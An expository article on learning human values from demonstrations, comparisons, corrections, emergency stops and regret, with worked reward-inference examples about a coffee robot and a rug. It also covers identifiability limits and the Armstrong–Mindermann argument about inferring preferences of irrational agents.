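# Learning human values from mistakes, corrections and regret rather than demonstrations

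## Demonstrations, corrections, explanations and regret as evidence of values

Value learning is research on getting AI systems to infer what people care about from what they do and say. The classic source of evidence is a demonstration, in which a person shows how to do a task well. Another source is what people reject, as when they stop a machine halfway, correct what it was doing, explain what went wrong, or regret a choice they made.

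Systems have to infer values because nobody manages to write them all down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You don't add that the friend shouldn't break your plates, because any human helper takes that for granted. The owner of a household robot would easily forget to specify it for the same reason. Even when the designer remembers everything that matters, trade-offs are hard to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) points out that for a task like driving, it is hard to write down exactly how much of one good thing to give up for another. A written objective can also backfire. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early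 because staying in it meant negative rewards.

Designers still write down the behavior they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents a formal public framework for how the company's models should behave. Such a document can settle a lot, but the people writing it can only include what occurs to them.

### Inferring a reward function

Formal work represents what a person values as a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour or outcomes. Usually it scores a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions that makes up one run of behaviour, and it does so through *features*, which are measurable properties such as how close a cup passes to a laptop. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use the simplest version:

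$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of its feature values and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one per feature. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights, so the robot learns the person's values by estimating $\theta$.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, contrast it with behavioural cloning, in which the system copies what the expert did. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system assumes that the expert did well by some reward function and looks for functions that would make this true. There are always several. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the method, begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which the observed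 behaviour is optimal. The reward functions consistent with the evidence form the *feasible set*, which is large for a single demonstration. It even includes the function that scores everything zero, because under that function all behaviour is equally good.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. In the version that Kaufmann and colleagues treat as standard, people pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their picks. The model then trains to score well on this function and produces new behaviour for people to judge. The method is best known for its use on large language models.

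### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Losey and O'Malley also give a useful running example. A household robot is carrying coffee to its owner, with a laptop along the way. The robot can already avoid collisions, but it has no information about whether the owner minds coffee being carried over the laptop, the table, or both.

The owner might start with a *demonstration*, performing the task to show the robot how to do it. For a robot arm, according to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), this means guiding the arm by hand through the entire task. The owner typically does this before the robot has tried anything, either on their own initiative or at the designer's request. It is hard work because an arm has many joints and people struggle to steer all of them well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based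 Constraint Inference* (2026) adds that detailed expert demonstrations are often expensive and slow to collect, and sometimes infeasible. Still, most people find it much easier to demonstrate a task than to program a robot to do it.

A *comparison* takes a few seconds. The robot plays back two runs, one over the laptop and one around it, and the owner says which is better. Normally the system asks for this judgment after the runs are finished. But each answer contains very little information, so a learner can easily credit the wrong feature, as Kaufmann and colleagues warn. If the run around the laptop was also slower, for example, the learner might infer that the owner prefers slower runs.

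Now suppose the owner sees the cup drifting towards the laptop and grabs the arm. This is an *intervention*, a decision to interrupt a system while it acts. The owner starts it, and most of the effort is in watching the system. The simplest intervention is an emergency stop, which doesn't indicate what the system should do instead.

If the owner then pushes the arm sideways so that the cup goes around the laptop, the push is a *correction*, a change that a person makes to a system's behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat when people step in and how they then change the behaviour as separate evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues use the terms differently, calling any improvement made during the act an "intervention" and reserving "correction" for one made afterwards. The person usually starts a correction, during the run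 or after it, and has to think of a better movement as well as carry it out. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can instead rearrange the scene, which here would mean picking up the laptop. When the system produces text or code, the correction is an *edit*.

A *failure explanation* states what was wrong with a behaviour and why, as in "You went over the laptop, and a spill would have wrecked it." Owners can volunteer one or the system can ask for one, usually after the run. It can name the feature that mattered, even if nothing spilled. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an owner telling a robot that the way it dusted could have damaged some delicate glasses. Giving an explanation takes little effort, but knowing what to say may be harder. Papadopoulos and Vouros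 (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, observe that in many settings experts cannot state their own constraints, because these are bound up with their expertise.

*Regret*, the last kind of evidence, is the feeling after the fact that another choice would have been better. The owner watched the cup pass over the laptop and did nothing, and when the coffee spilled, thought, "I should have stopped it." Regret can arise unprompted within seconds, or months later in response to a survey question. Reporting it takes little effort, but by then the spill may have ruined the keyboard.

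Machine-learning papers also use "regret" for a quantity that an algorithm computes rather than a feeling. This *technical regret* is the reward lost by departing from the best available behaviour. A robot that takes a slightly long route on every trip accumulates technical regret, even if its owner never notices and so doesn't regret anything.

Several of these signals fit a single formal model, in which a person chooses from a set of options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this model for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The signals still differ considerably in what they leave uncertain about the person's values.

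### What a good demonstration leaves out

Suppose the owner demonstrates the coffee run ten times, always along the far side of the table, and the cup never comes within a metre of the laptop. The owner may have been avoiding the laptop, or the far side may just be the quickest way to the armchair. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) describe this ambiguity in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*: if a learner represents the thing to be avoided as a penalty, it becomes unclear whether a given motion avoided the penalty or simply served the task.

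The problem is worse when the demonstrator is skilled. A skilled person seldom comes near what they want avoided, so the demonstrations contain few moments when wanting to avoid it affected what they did. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Kim and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose between two candidate constraints that differ only in situations the expert never visits.

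The robot still has to act in those situations. According to Kim and colleagues, many earlier methods end up forbidding everything the expert did not do, which mistakes untaken actions for unsafe ones and would put most of the kitchen off limits. The opposite error is to cross unfamiliar ground because the expected reward is high. Papadopoulos and Vouros designed their algorithm to avoid both errors.

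Demonstrations are much better evidence of values when the demonstrator passed up a shortcut. Suppose the straight path over the laptop is half as long as the way around, and the owner walks around anyway. Chou and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both build on such cases. If an expert was good at the task and ignored a better-scoring route, the expert was probably following an unstated rule against it. This inference works only if the learner already knows how routes are scored on the task and the expert had no other reason for the detour. If the owner took the long way for the view from the window, the robot would learn to avoid an acceptable path.

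Varied tasks also help, because a rule about laptops should hold whether the robot is serving coffee or clearing plates. But identifying a constraint exactly takes a lot of variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have as many suitably different expert policies (ways of choosing actions) as there are pairs of situation and action. In a toy kitchen with 100 floor squares and four possible moves, that is 400 policies.

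People also often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, which Kaufmann and colleagues list among the limits of demonstrations. The owner may swing a cup over the laptop, trusting their own hand, but be appalled when the robot does the same.

Designers still have reason to use demonstrations. Unlike a bare rejection, a demonstration gives the robot one complete route that, with luck, the owner finds acceptable. A robot that repeats it in the same kitchen will deliver the coffee. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar method, which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and has the robot play a mixture of the safe trajectories it has been shown. They fairly object that such a robot might do extremely badly on a new task, but it has a safe solution for the old one.

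An emergency stop is far less informative because it doesn't show what, if anything, the robot did wrong. The owner may have been worried about the laptop, the speed or the tilt of the cup, or may have stopped the robot because the doorbell rang. A robot that never moves would be consistent with every stop. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class emergency stops as a supplement, since they contain too little information to learn a reward function from alone.

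A push contains more information but still doesn't fully specify what the person wants. In Losey and O'Malley's example, the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, and because the table is nearby, the robot learns to avoid the table too, although the owner may want the cup to go that way. Their model assumes only that the corrected trajectory scores higher than the original, $R(\xi_h) > R(\xi)$, not that it is the best one. Wang and Fitzgerald similarly argue that a correction may be an acceptable recovery from the robot's current position rather than the route the person would have chosen from the start. They add that people's decisions to step in don't always match whether the robot was failing.

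The objection to learning from demonstrations is therefore strongest when nothing tempted the demonstrator. Learning from rejections is most open to objection when the robot has no acceptable behaviour to fall back on. Designers often use both. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the learner starts from demonstrations and is then refined with comparisons.

### What people disvalue, and how strongly

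A signal that shows the owner minds the laptop and not the table may be nearly useless for finding out *how much* the owner minds.

A made-up calculation shows why. Suppose every metre of travel subtracts one point and passing over the laptop subtracts $w$ points. The direct route is two metres long and crosses the laptop, so it scores $-2 - w$. The detour is three metres long and scores $-3$. An owner who cares only about these two things will push the arm onto the detour whenever $w$ is greater than 1. Owners with $w = 2$ and $w = 2000$ make the same push, so the robot can conclude only that $w$ exceeds 1. To tell them apart, it needs a case where avoiding the laptop takes a much longer detour. If the only other route is thirty metres through the hall, the first owner lets the cup pass over the laptop and the second sends the robot through the hall. The strength of a disvalue is how much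 the person would give up to avoid the thing, and a single rejection that requires giving up little sets only a lower bound on it. The same is true when a person passes up a shortcut in a demonstration.

Some disvalues may not allow trade-offs. Chou and colleagues argue that a self-driving car must avoid collisions, and that a penalty of any size misdescribes this requirement. If they are right, a designer also has to find out which disvalues people would trade off against other goals.

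Comparisons can correctly show which outcome is worse but mislead about how much worse it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* points to harms that cascade, where one violation sets off further failures. For example, spilled coffee can ruin a laptop's keyboard, then its drive, then a week's work. The costs of such events have a heavy tail, meaning that rare cases are enormously worse than typical ones, but the usual statistical model of comparisons assumes a symmetric spread. The owner may correctly label every run in which the robot carries coffee over the laptop as the worse one, yet the learned costs still come out too low on average, which leads the robot to take dangerous risks.

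One remedy is to let people indicate how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that this makes people's answers more useful. Ratings of single runs are less promising, because they have no reference point and the rater has to keep the scale consistent from day to day. Whether people respond at all may also be informative. Metz and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are optional, a click indicates a very good or very bad reaction, and silence can count as tacit agreement. This reading of silence assumes that the person was paying attention.

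The intensity of someone's regret can depend on luck as well as on how strongly they hold a value. If two owners care equally about their laptops and both let a cup pass over them, but only one cup spills, that owner may well feel far more regret. A system that used the intensity of regret directly to measure the strength of a value would wrongly infer that the two owners have different values.

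## What theory and simulation say each signal can reveal

A learner has to treat a push on a robot's arm, a demonstration and a press of the off switch as the same kind of evidence before it can compare them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) do this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by modelling every signal as a choice the person made because it led to behaviour they wanted.

The learner first has to identify the *choice set*, the options the person is assumed to have chosen from. In a comparison, the system shows both options. In most other cases nobody lists them and the learner has to guess. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could presumably have left it running. The learner then maps each option to the trajectory it leads to, because a reward function scores trajectories and can't score the press of a button. Finally, it assumes that people tend to choose options with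 high-scoring trajectories:

$$P(c^* \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here $C$ is the choice set, $c^*$ is the option the person chose, and $\psi(c)$ is the trajectory that option $c$ leads to. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they become nearly certain to pick the best one. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that the person falls short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, and nothing else about how they choose.

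For a person who never errs, the formula reduces to an inequality:

$$R(\psi(c^*)) \ge R(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Each inequality removes some reward functions from the feasible set, namely those under which the person would have chosen something else.

### Putting a price on a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that moves across a grid with a rug in it. In a version with made-up scores, reaching the far side of the room earns $g$ points, each step on the rug loses $r$, and each extra step loses $d$. Crossing the rug takes three rug steps, so it scores $g - 3r$. Going round takes two extra steps and scores $g - 2d$. A robot that never sets off scores 0. The learner has to estimate $r$, how much the owner minds the robot stepping on the rug.

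| Signal | What the owner chose | Inequality | Lower bound on $r$ if $d = 1$ and $g = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Going round rather than crossing | $3r \ge 2d$ | 0.67 |
| Correction | Moving the robot from the crossing to the way round | $3r \ge 2d$ | 0.67 |
| Demonstration | Going round rather than doing anything else | $3r \ge 2d$ and $g \ge 2d$ | 0.67 |
| Switch-off before the rug | A halted robot rather than a crossing | $3r \ge g$ | 3.33 |

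For the comparison and the correction, the learner starts from $g - 2d \ge g - 3r$. The $g$ cancels, so neither signal shows whether the trip was worth making. The demonstration does, because the owner could also have stayed put for a score of 0, so going round must score at least that much, giving $g - 2d \ge 0$.

For the switch-off, Jeon and colleagues treat the options as pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it keeps the robot where it is for the rest of the run, which scores 0, while doing nothing lets it cross the rug, which scores $g - 3r$. Choosing to press therefore implies $0 \ge g - 3r$. This lower bound on $r$ is five times as high as the one from the other signals, because the owner gave up a trip worth 10 points to keep the robot off the rug, whereas going round would have lost only 2.

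The model also gives an upper bound on $r$ if the owner watches the robot cross and does not press the button. In that case $g - 3r \ge 0$, so $r$ is at most 3.33.

None of this works in a room without a rug. No path there has any rug steps, so $r$ never appears in an inequality, and even a thousand demonstrations would leave it unconstrained. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves more generally that if the trajectories available in one environment never differ in some respect that matters in another, even unlimited feedback in the first leaves the reward function ambiguous.

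Jeon and colleagues describe two readings of a correction. The table uses the weaker one, in which the new path only has to be better than the old one. In the stronger reading, the owner chose this push over every other push they could have given. This gives more inequalities but is riskier, because a person who shoves a heavy robot out of the way may not be aiming for the best path.

Complaints fit the model too. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, rather than for scoring below some fixed standard. A learner should therefore conclude that the behaviour the person expected scores at least as high as what the robot did. They don't model regret, but a statement of regret could work the same way. A learner could infer from "I should have sent it round" that going round scores higher than what happened. "I wish I hadn't done that"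 is much less useful, because the learner doesn't know what the person would have done instead.

### How much weight to put on one choice

Real owners make mistakes, and $\beta$ determines how the learner handles them. Suppose $r = 2$, so that crossing scores 4 and going round scores 8. The owner then picks the way round 98% of the time if $\beta = 1$, but only 60% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$.

Now suppose this owner slips once and picks the crossing. If the learner assumes $\beta = 0.1$, the choice is unsurprising. If it assumes $\beta = 5$, someone with $r = 2$ would choose this way only about twice in a billion times, so the learner almost rules out the true value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$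 rises. Assuming too low a $\beta$ does much less damage. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains a best fit whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. The paper recommends assuming a lower $\beta$ when no good estimate is available.

They also suggest estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of signal, by asking people to give feedback according to a reward function that the learner already knows. In a study with seven people, this improved the learner's inferences from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It's unclear how a designer would do this outside a laboratory, since people can't easily adopt someone else's values.

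### When the learner misreads the options

The switch-off gave the highest bound on $r$, but that bound depends heavily on what the learner assumes the owner could have done.

Suppose $r$ is really 1. The owner would like the robot to go round, but steering it there takes 2 points of effort on top of the 2 points lost to the detour. Letting the robot cross would lose 3 points. Pressing the button and carrying the robot's load over by hand loses only 2 in all, so the owner presses the button. A learner that assumes the only alternative was to do nothing, and that a halted robot means a failed trip, concludes that $r$ is at least 3.33, more than three times its real value. But stopping the robot actually lost the owner only 2 points, so the stop only supports $3r \ge 2$, the same bound as a correction gives.

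More data won't fix this, because an owner who always finds the button handier will produce the same wrong inequality every day, and the learner will grow more confident in it. Jeon and colleagues mention a possible extension of the model in which people trade reward against their own effort. The learner would then need to know how much effort each signal takes the owner.

Stopping the robot late can also mislead the learner. Suppose the owner reacts late and the robot halts one step onto the rug. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, a halted robot stays where it is until the run ends. If five time steps remain and each step on the rug lowers the score by $r$, halting scores $-6r$, while crossing would have scored $g - 3r$. The learner infers that $-6r \ge g - 3r$, so $r$ is at most $-3.33$, and concludes that the owner likes having the robot on the rug.

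Ghosal and colleagues define the options differently. Their simulated person sees the robot's planned path and picks the best moment to end the run. The late stop now implies that the owner preferred one rug step to none, so $r$ can't be positive. But the owner also preferred one rug step to a completed crossing, which requires $r$ to be at least 5. No value of $r$ satisfies both, so the learner has to treat the stop as an error, even though the owner's behavior and values are the same in each case.

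A learner can sometimes infer more from being switched off if it knows what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot in a grid with lava, where a person could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so the person switched the robot off. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that ignored them. In another layout, the person had a good correction available and used it, so the learner could infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered.

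These gains depended on people choosing deliberately between the two signals. A learner that assumed a deliberate choice did badly when the simulated person picked at random. An owner who presses whatever is nearest is choosing almost at random.

Misreading the options a person had is one way a learner's model of that person can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model of how people act on their preferences will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred values. They cite earlier work in which misreading the options was catastrophic in some cases. Even a learner that reads every option correctly can't separate values from irrationality by watching behaviour alone.

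### Which signals narrow the feasible set fastest

If the options are known and the feedback contains no mistakes, one can count how many reward functions are consistent with the feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* does this for a small grid with two features. For each kind of signal, the simulation draws a random batch of queries, collects the resulting inequalities, and measures what share of the possible weights satisfies them all.

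With five queries of each kind, demonstrations leave the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited data, comparisons leave the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

Demonstrations reveal the most early on because each one gives many inequalities, while a comparison, correction or stop gives only one. At every square the demonstrator passes through, the move they made must be at least as good as every other move they could have made. In the simulation, one demonstration cut the feasible set to a narrow wedge.

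But demonstrations soon stop providing new information, because all of their inequalities concern the best behaviour. An owner who always takes the two-step detour will never show whether they'd prefer a crossing to an eight-step detour, since they have no reason to do either. Asking them to compare the two can reveal this. Suppose the owner prefers a seven-step detour to a crossing, but prefers a crossing to an eight-step detour. Then $3r$ lies between 7 and 8, and $r$ lies between 2.33 and 2.67. This range is far tighter than any in the table, and it bounds the strength of the disvalue from both sides.

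Corrections can also rank two mediocre paths, but only if both start from the same place. Stops are the most limited signal, because each one only compares a run with the same run cut short. A robot heading straight across the rug takes no extra steps, so stopping it shows how the person weighs crossing the rug against reaching the goal, but not how long a detour they would accept to avoid the rug.

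The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller set than unlimited amounts of any other signal, provided the comparisons add at least one ranking that the other signal doesn't imply. The order of the other three signals comes from a worked example on the same small grid, so it may not hold elsewhere.

The reversal also takes many queries. After 20 queries in the simulation, comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations, while corrections and stops had levelled off well short of both. These queries were random, and a learner that chooses its queries can do better. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner pick the most useful query in each of ten rounds, using larger grids. Demonstrations again revealed a lot early and then levelled off, while comparisons were slower but eventually revealed more. Starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons worked well,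 which supports the common arrangement that Kaufmann and colleagues describe.

That recipe assumes competent demonstrators. Ghosal and colleagues found that when simulated people choose very noisily, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations, even if people are equally noisy at both. Someone demonstrating at random can do many different things, most of which reveal little about what they value. A comparison limits them to two options, and the learner can pick two that differ in a useful way.

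### A smaller set can still leave the disvalue unknown

The size of the feasible set measures overall uncertainty, so it can shrink a lot while the learner finds out nothing about the thing the owner wants to avoid.

In the rug example with $d = 1$, suppose the learner initially knows only that $g$ is between 0 and 20 and $r$ is between 0 and 10. The owner demonstrates a trip in a room with no rug, where reaching the goal takes ten extra steps. The learner infers that $g$ is at least 10, which removes half of the feasible set. A correction from crossing the rug to going round it removes only 7%, so the demonstration is about seven times as informative by this measure. But the learner learns nothing about $r$ from the demonstration, whereas the correction shows that the owner minds the rug at all.

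The lava experiments in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* show the same thing. Touching lava cost 8 points, far more than anything else, so avoiding it was most of what the learner needed to know. When the simulation drew queries at random, stops led to better behaviour in new layouts than comparisons did, even though stops leave the largest feasible set. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen runs seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons were about something less important.

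This is the best support in these simulations for the idea that rejections are good at revealing disvalue. But the simulated teacher knew the true reward function and never pressed the button late or for convenience. The advantage also disappeared when an algorithm chose the queries well. Average technical regret across the 50 lava layouts then fell to zero with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, but stayed at 0.188 with stops. Stops are good for locating a hazard, but a robot also has to know what to do once it has avoided the hazard.

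### What stays ambiguous with infinite data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what a learner still couldn't know even with infinite data and exactly the right model of the person. It covers demonstrations and comparisons but not corrections or stops. But in the choice model, corrections and stops are much like comparisons with a restricted set of options, so they shouldn't be expected to reveal more.

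Perfect demonstrators reveal which actions are best in the situations they visit, but their behaviour fits every reward function under which those actions are best equally well. In the rug room, their behaviour therefore sets only a lower bound on $r$, as the push did in the coffee example.

Imperfect demonstrators reveal more than perfect ones, as long as they follow the exponential formula, because the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. Two kinds of ambiguity still remain, and the first is usually harmless. A learner can't distinguish the true reward function from one that also adds 5 points for stepping onto the rug and takes 5 away for stepping off (with a small adjustment if later rewards count for less). The bonus and penalty cancel out, so the best route stays the same.

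The other ambiguity, which matters a great deal for disvalue, is that demonstrations reveal only the average reward of an action across its possible outcomes. Suppose a robot carrying the cup of coffee over the laptop spills it on 1% of passes. One owner loses 100 points only when it spills. Another loses 1 point on every pass, whether or not it spills, perhaps because watching it is nerve-racking. Both lose an average of 1 point per pass, so they behave identically, and no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. With a steadier robot that spills once in 10,000 passes, the first owner's average loss falls to 0.01 points and they would happily let the cup go over the laptop, but the second owner still loses 1 point per pass.

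Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If the chances of different outcomes change between training and use, a reward function that fits the training data perfectly can assign any average value to the affected actions. The result requires that reward can depend on how an action turns out, which is a natural assumption for accidents. A comparison would help here, because the first owner would have a strong preference between a pass that ended in a spill and one that didn't, while the second would be indifferent.

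When people compare options, those who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about their values than those who never do. Suppose $\beta = 1$ again. An owner with $r = 1$ picks going round over crossing 73% of the time, and an owner with $r = 2$ does so 98% of the time. With enough repetitions, the learner can infer the strength of each owner's disvalue from these percentages. If neither owner ever made mistakes, both would go round 100% of the time, and their answers would show only which route they prefer, not how strongly. Skalse and colleagues prove that infinitely many noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen.

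How bad this is depends on the environment. In the worst cases, perfect answers reveal only the order of preference, but in the best cases they determine everything about the reward function except its overall scale, which doesn't affect behaviour. The rug room with detours of many lengths comes close to the best case, because the owner's answers reveal the detour length at which crossing the rug becomes preferable.

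I am wary of estimating the strength of a preference from error rates. The estimate is right only if people's errors follow the exponential formula, and Skalse and colleagues say that many other patterns of error don't reveal how strong a preference is. If an owner who hates the rug answers correctly only 73% of the time because the questions are boring, the learner will infer that they barely mind it.

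Asking about gambles measures the strength of a preference more directly. Suppose an owner would accept a two-step detour to avoid a 1 in 50 chance of a spill, but not to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. If they weigh outcomes by their probability, a spill is as bad for them as 100 to 200 extra steps. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of such preferences determines the value of every full run, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. This works only if people treat small probabilities consistently.

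If the designer only wants the robot to behave well in the same environment, most of these sources provide enough information, even though they don't single out one reward function. Error-free comparisons are an exception in some environments where actions have uncertain outcomes, because a ranking alone doesn't determine whether a risk is worth taking.

### Mixing signals

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar things open within a single environment, and that data from several environments may help more.

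Simulations support both ideas. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a designer wrote a rough reward function for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a table. The function worked in two training scenes, but other reward functions that fitted those scenes equally well produced bad paths in new ones. One improved trajectory and one comparison eliminated those alternative functions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* describes an algorithm that first picks the environments that expose the most new inequalities, then picks queries within them. On simple grids, it reduced technical regret in unseen layouts to zero with every kind of signal, while the same number of random queries left substantial regret.

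In both of these studies, signals were exact inequalities and the reward function was a short list of weights. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) came closer to current practice by training neural networks to learn reward functions from both perfect and noisy signals. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain kinds of situation are, and preferences between such descriptions. Their ten environments included simulated walking robots and highway driving. For each kind of signal, they trained a reward function on 10,000 examples, then trained an agent to score well on it.

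Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. The good result for descriptions should be discounted somewhat. The simulator produced them by grouping similar moments and giving the learner the average true reward of each group, and a person explaining what went wrong can't supply 10,000 accurate numbers.

Averaging the reward functions from all six signals matched the best single signal for a running robot called HalfCheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than a single signal did on average, and sometimes worse. In a simpler preliminary test on HalfCheetah, every pair of signals that left out corrections did better than either signal alone. Corrections were the weakest signal in that test, and mixtures that included them did worse.

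That poor result for corrections may not apply to physical ones, such as a push on the arm. In the simulation, the robot was reset to the start of a stretch of poor behaviour, and an expert agent redid the whole stretch. The learner then had to work out which of the many differences between the two versions made the expert's better. An owner who nudges the cup away from the laptop changes far fewer things at once.

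Metz and colleagues also compared the learned reward functions with the true ones. Those learned from demonstrations and corrections were the least similar, but some of them still trained good agents. Agents controlling a simulated humanoid, for example, came close to expert performance using reward functions that correlated poorly with the true one. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned what someone values, and a mismatch could matter once the system meets a situation that training didn't cover.

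## Why theory needs an assumption to tell values from mistakes

Suppose the owner of the coffee robot can send the cup over the laptop or around it, and one morning they send it over. That was a mistake if they cared more about the laptop than about getting their coffee quickly, but a sensible choice if they were in a hurry and the laptop was old. Calling it a mistake assumes we already know what the owner wanted, which is what a value learner is supposed to find out.

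The choice model in the last section avoids this problem by assuming that people usually pick the better option and make mistakes at random. But many human errors are systematic. An owner who overestimates how steady the robot is will have it carry the cup over the laptop every day, and a learner that treats errors as random will conclude that the owner doesn't mind the risk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know in advance how rational the person is.

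### One behaviour, many explanations

The theory represents a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns what the person wants into behaviour and includes all of their skill, biases and lapses. The learner can observe only the person's behaviour, $p(R)$.

Now suppose an owner sends the cup around the laptop every time. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Score for going around | Score for going over | What the owner does |
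|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | 1 | −1 | Goes around |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | −1 | 1 | Goes around |
| Indifferent: goes around whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Goes around |

The rational owner wants to protect the laptop, while the anti-rational owner wants the cup to go over it and fails every time. Watching them in other rooms doesn't help tell them apart. If the detour gets so long that the rational owner would rather risk the laptop, the anti-rational owner switches routes too, because the two still score every route in exactly opposite ways. $-p(-R)$ is always the same behaviour as $p(R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative.

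Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. So a learner that assumes nothing about the planner cannot use behaviour to rule out any reward function.

A robot has to act on the reward function it infers, so it matters which one it picks, even when several explain the owner's behavior equally well. In physics, two theories that make identical predictions can be used interchangeably, as Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. In the table, a robot that always goes around loses 2 points per trip if the owner is anti-rational, and one that always goes over loses 2 if the owner is rational. Flipping a coin loses 1 on average either way, and no strategy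 guarantees a smaller average loss. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems that learn from personal records. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, any method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is.

Two fairly ordinary people can be as hard to tell apart as a rational agent and a perfectly anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big and think, based on his confidence, that he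 has the better hand. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

One might reply that the learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Nobody believes the owner is anti-rational, so perhaps that explanation is needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Turning the rational owner into the anti-rational one takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length. The two explanations are about equally simple, even though they imply opposite things about what the owner wants.

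The indifferent owner is a worse problem because this explanation is nearly as short as possible. Any explanation that fits the owner's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The indifferent planner is just that description plus an instruction to ignore the reward function.

A sensible explanation, with real wants and real biases, is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. To cover anchoring, in which people offer more for something after hearing a high but irrelevant number, the explanation would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which behaviour counts as irrational, and people disagree about that across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. If the conjecture is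 right, a learner that prefers simplicity will favour the view that the owner wants nothing.

The result depends on how one measures simplicity. A contrived programming language could express the correct explanation in a single character, so the argument needs a language that wasn't designed to favor a particular explanation. The result still holds if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine-learning systems use.

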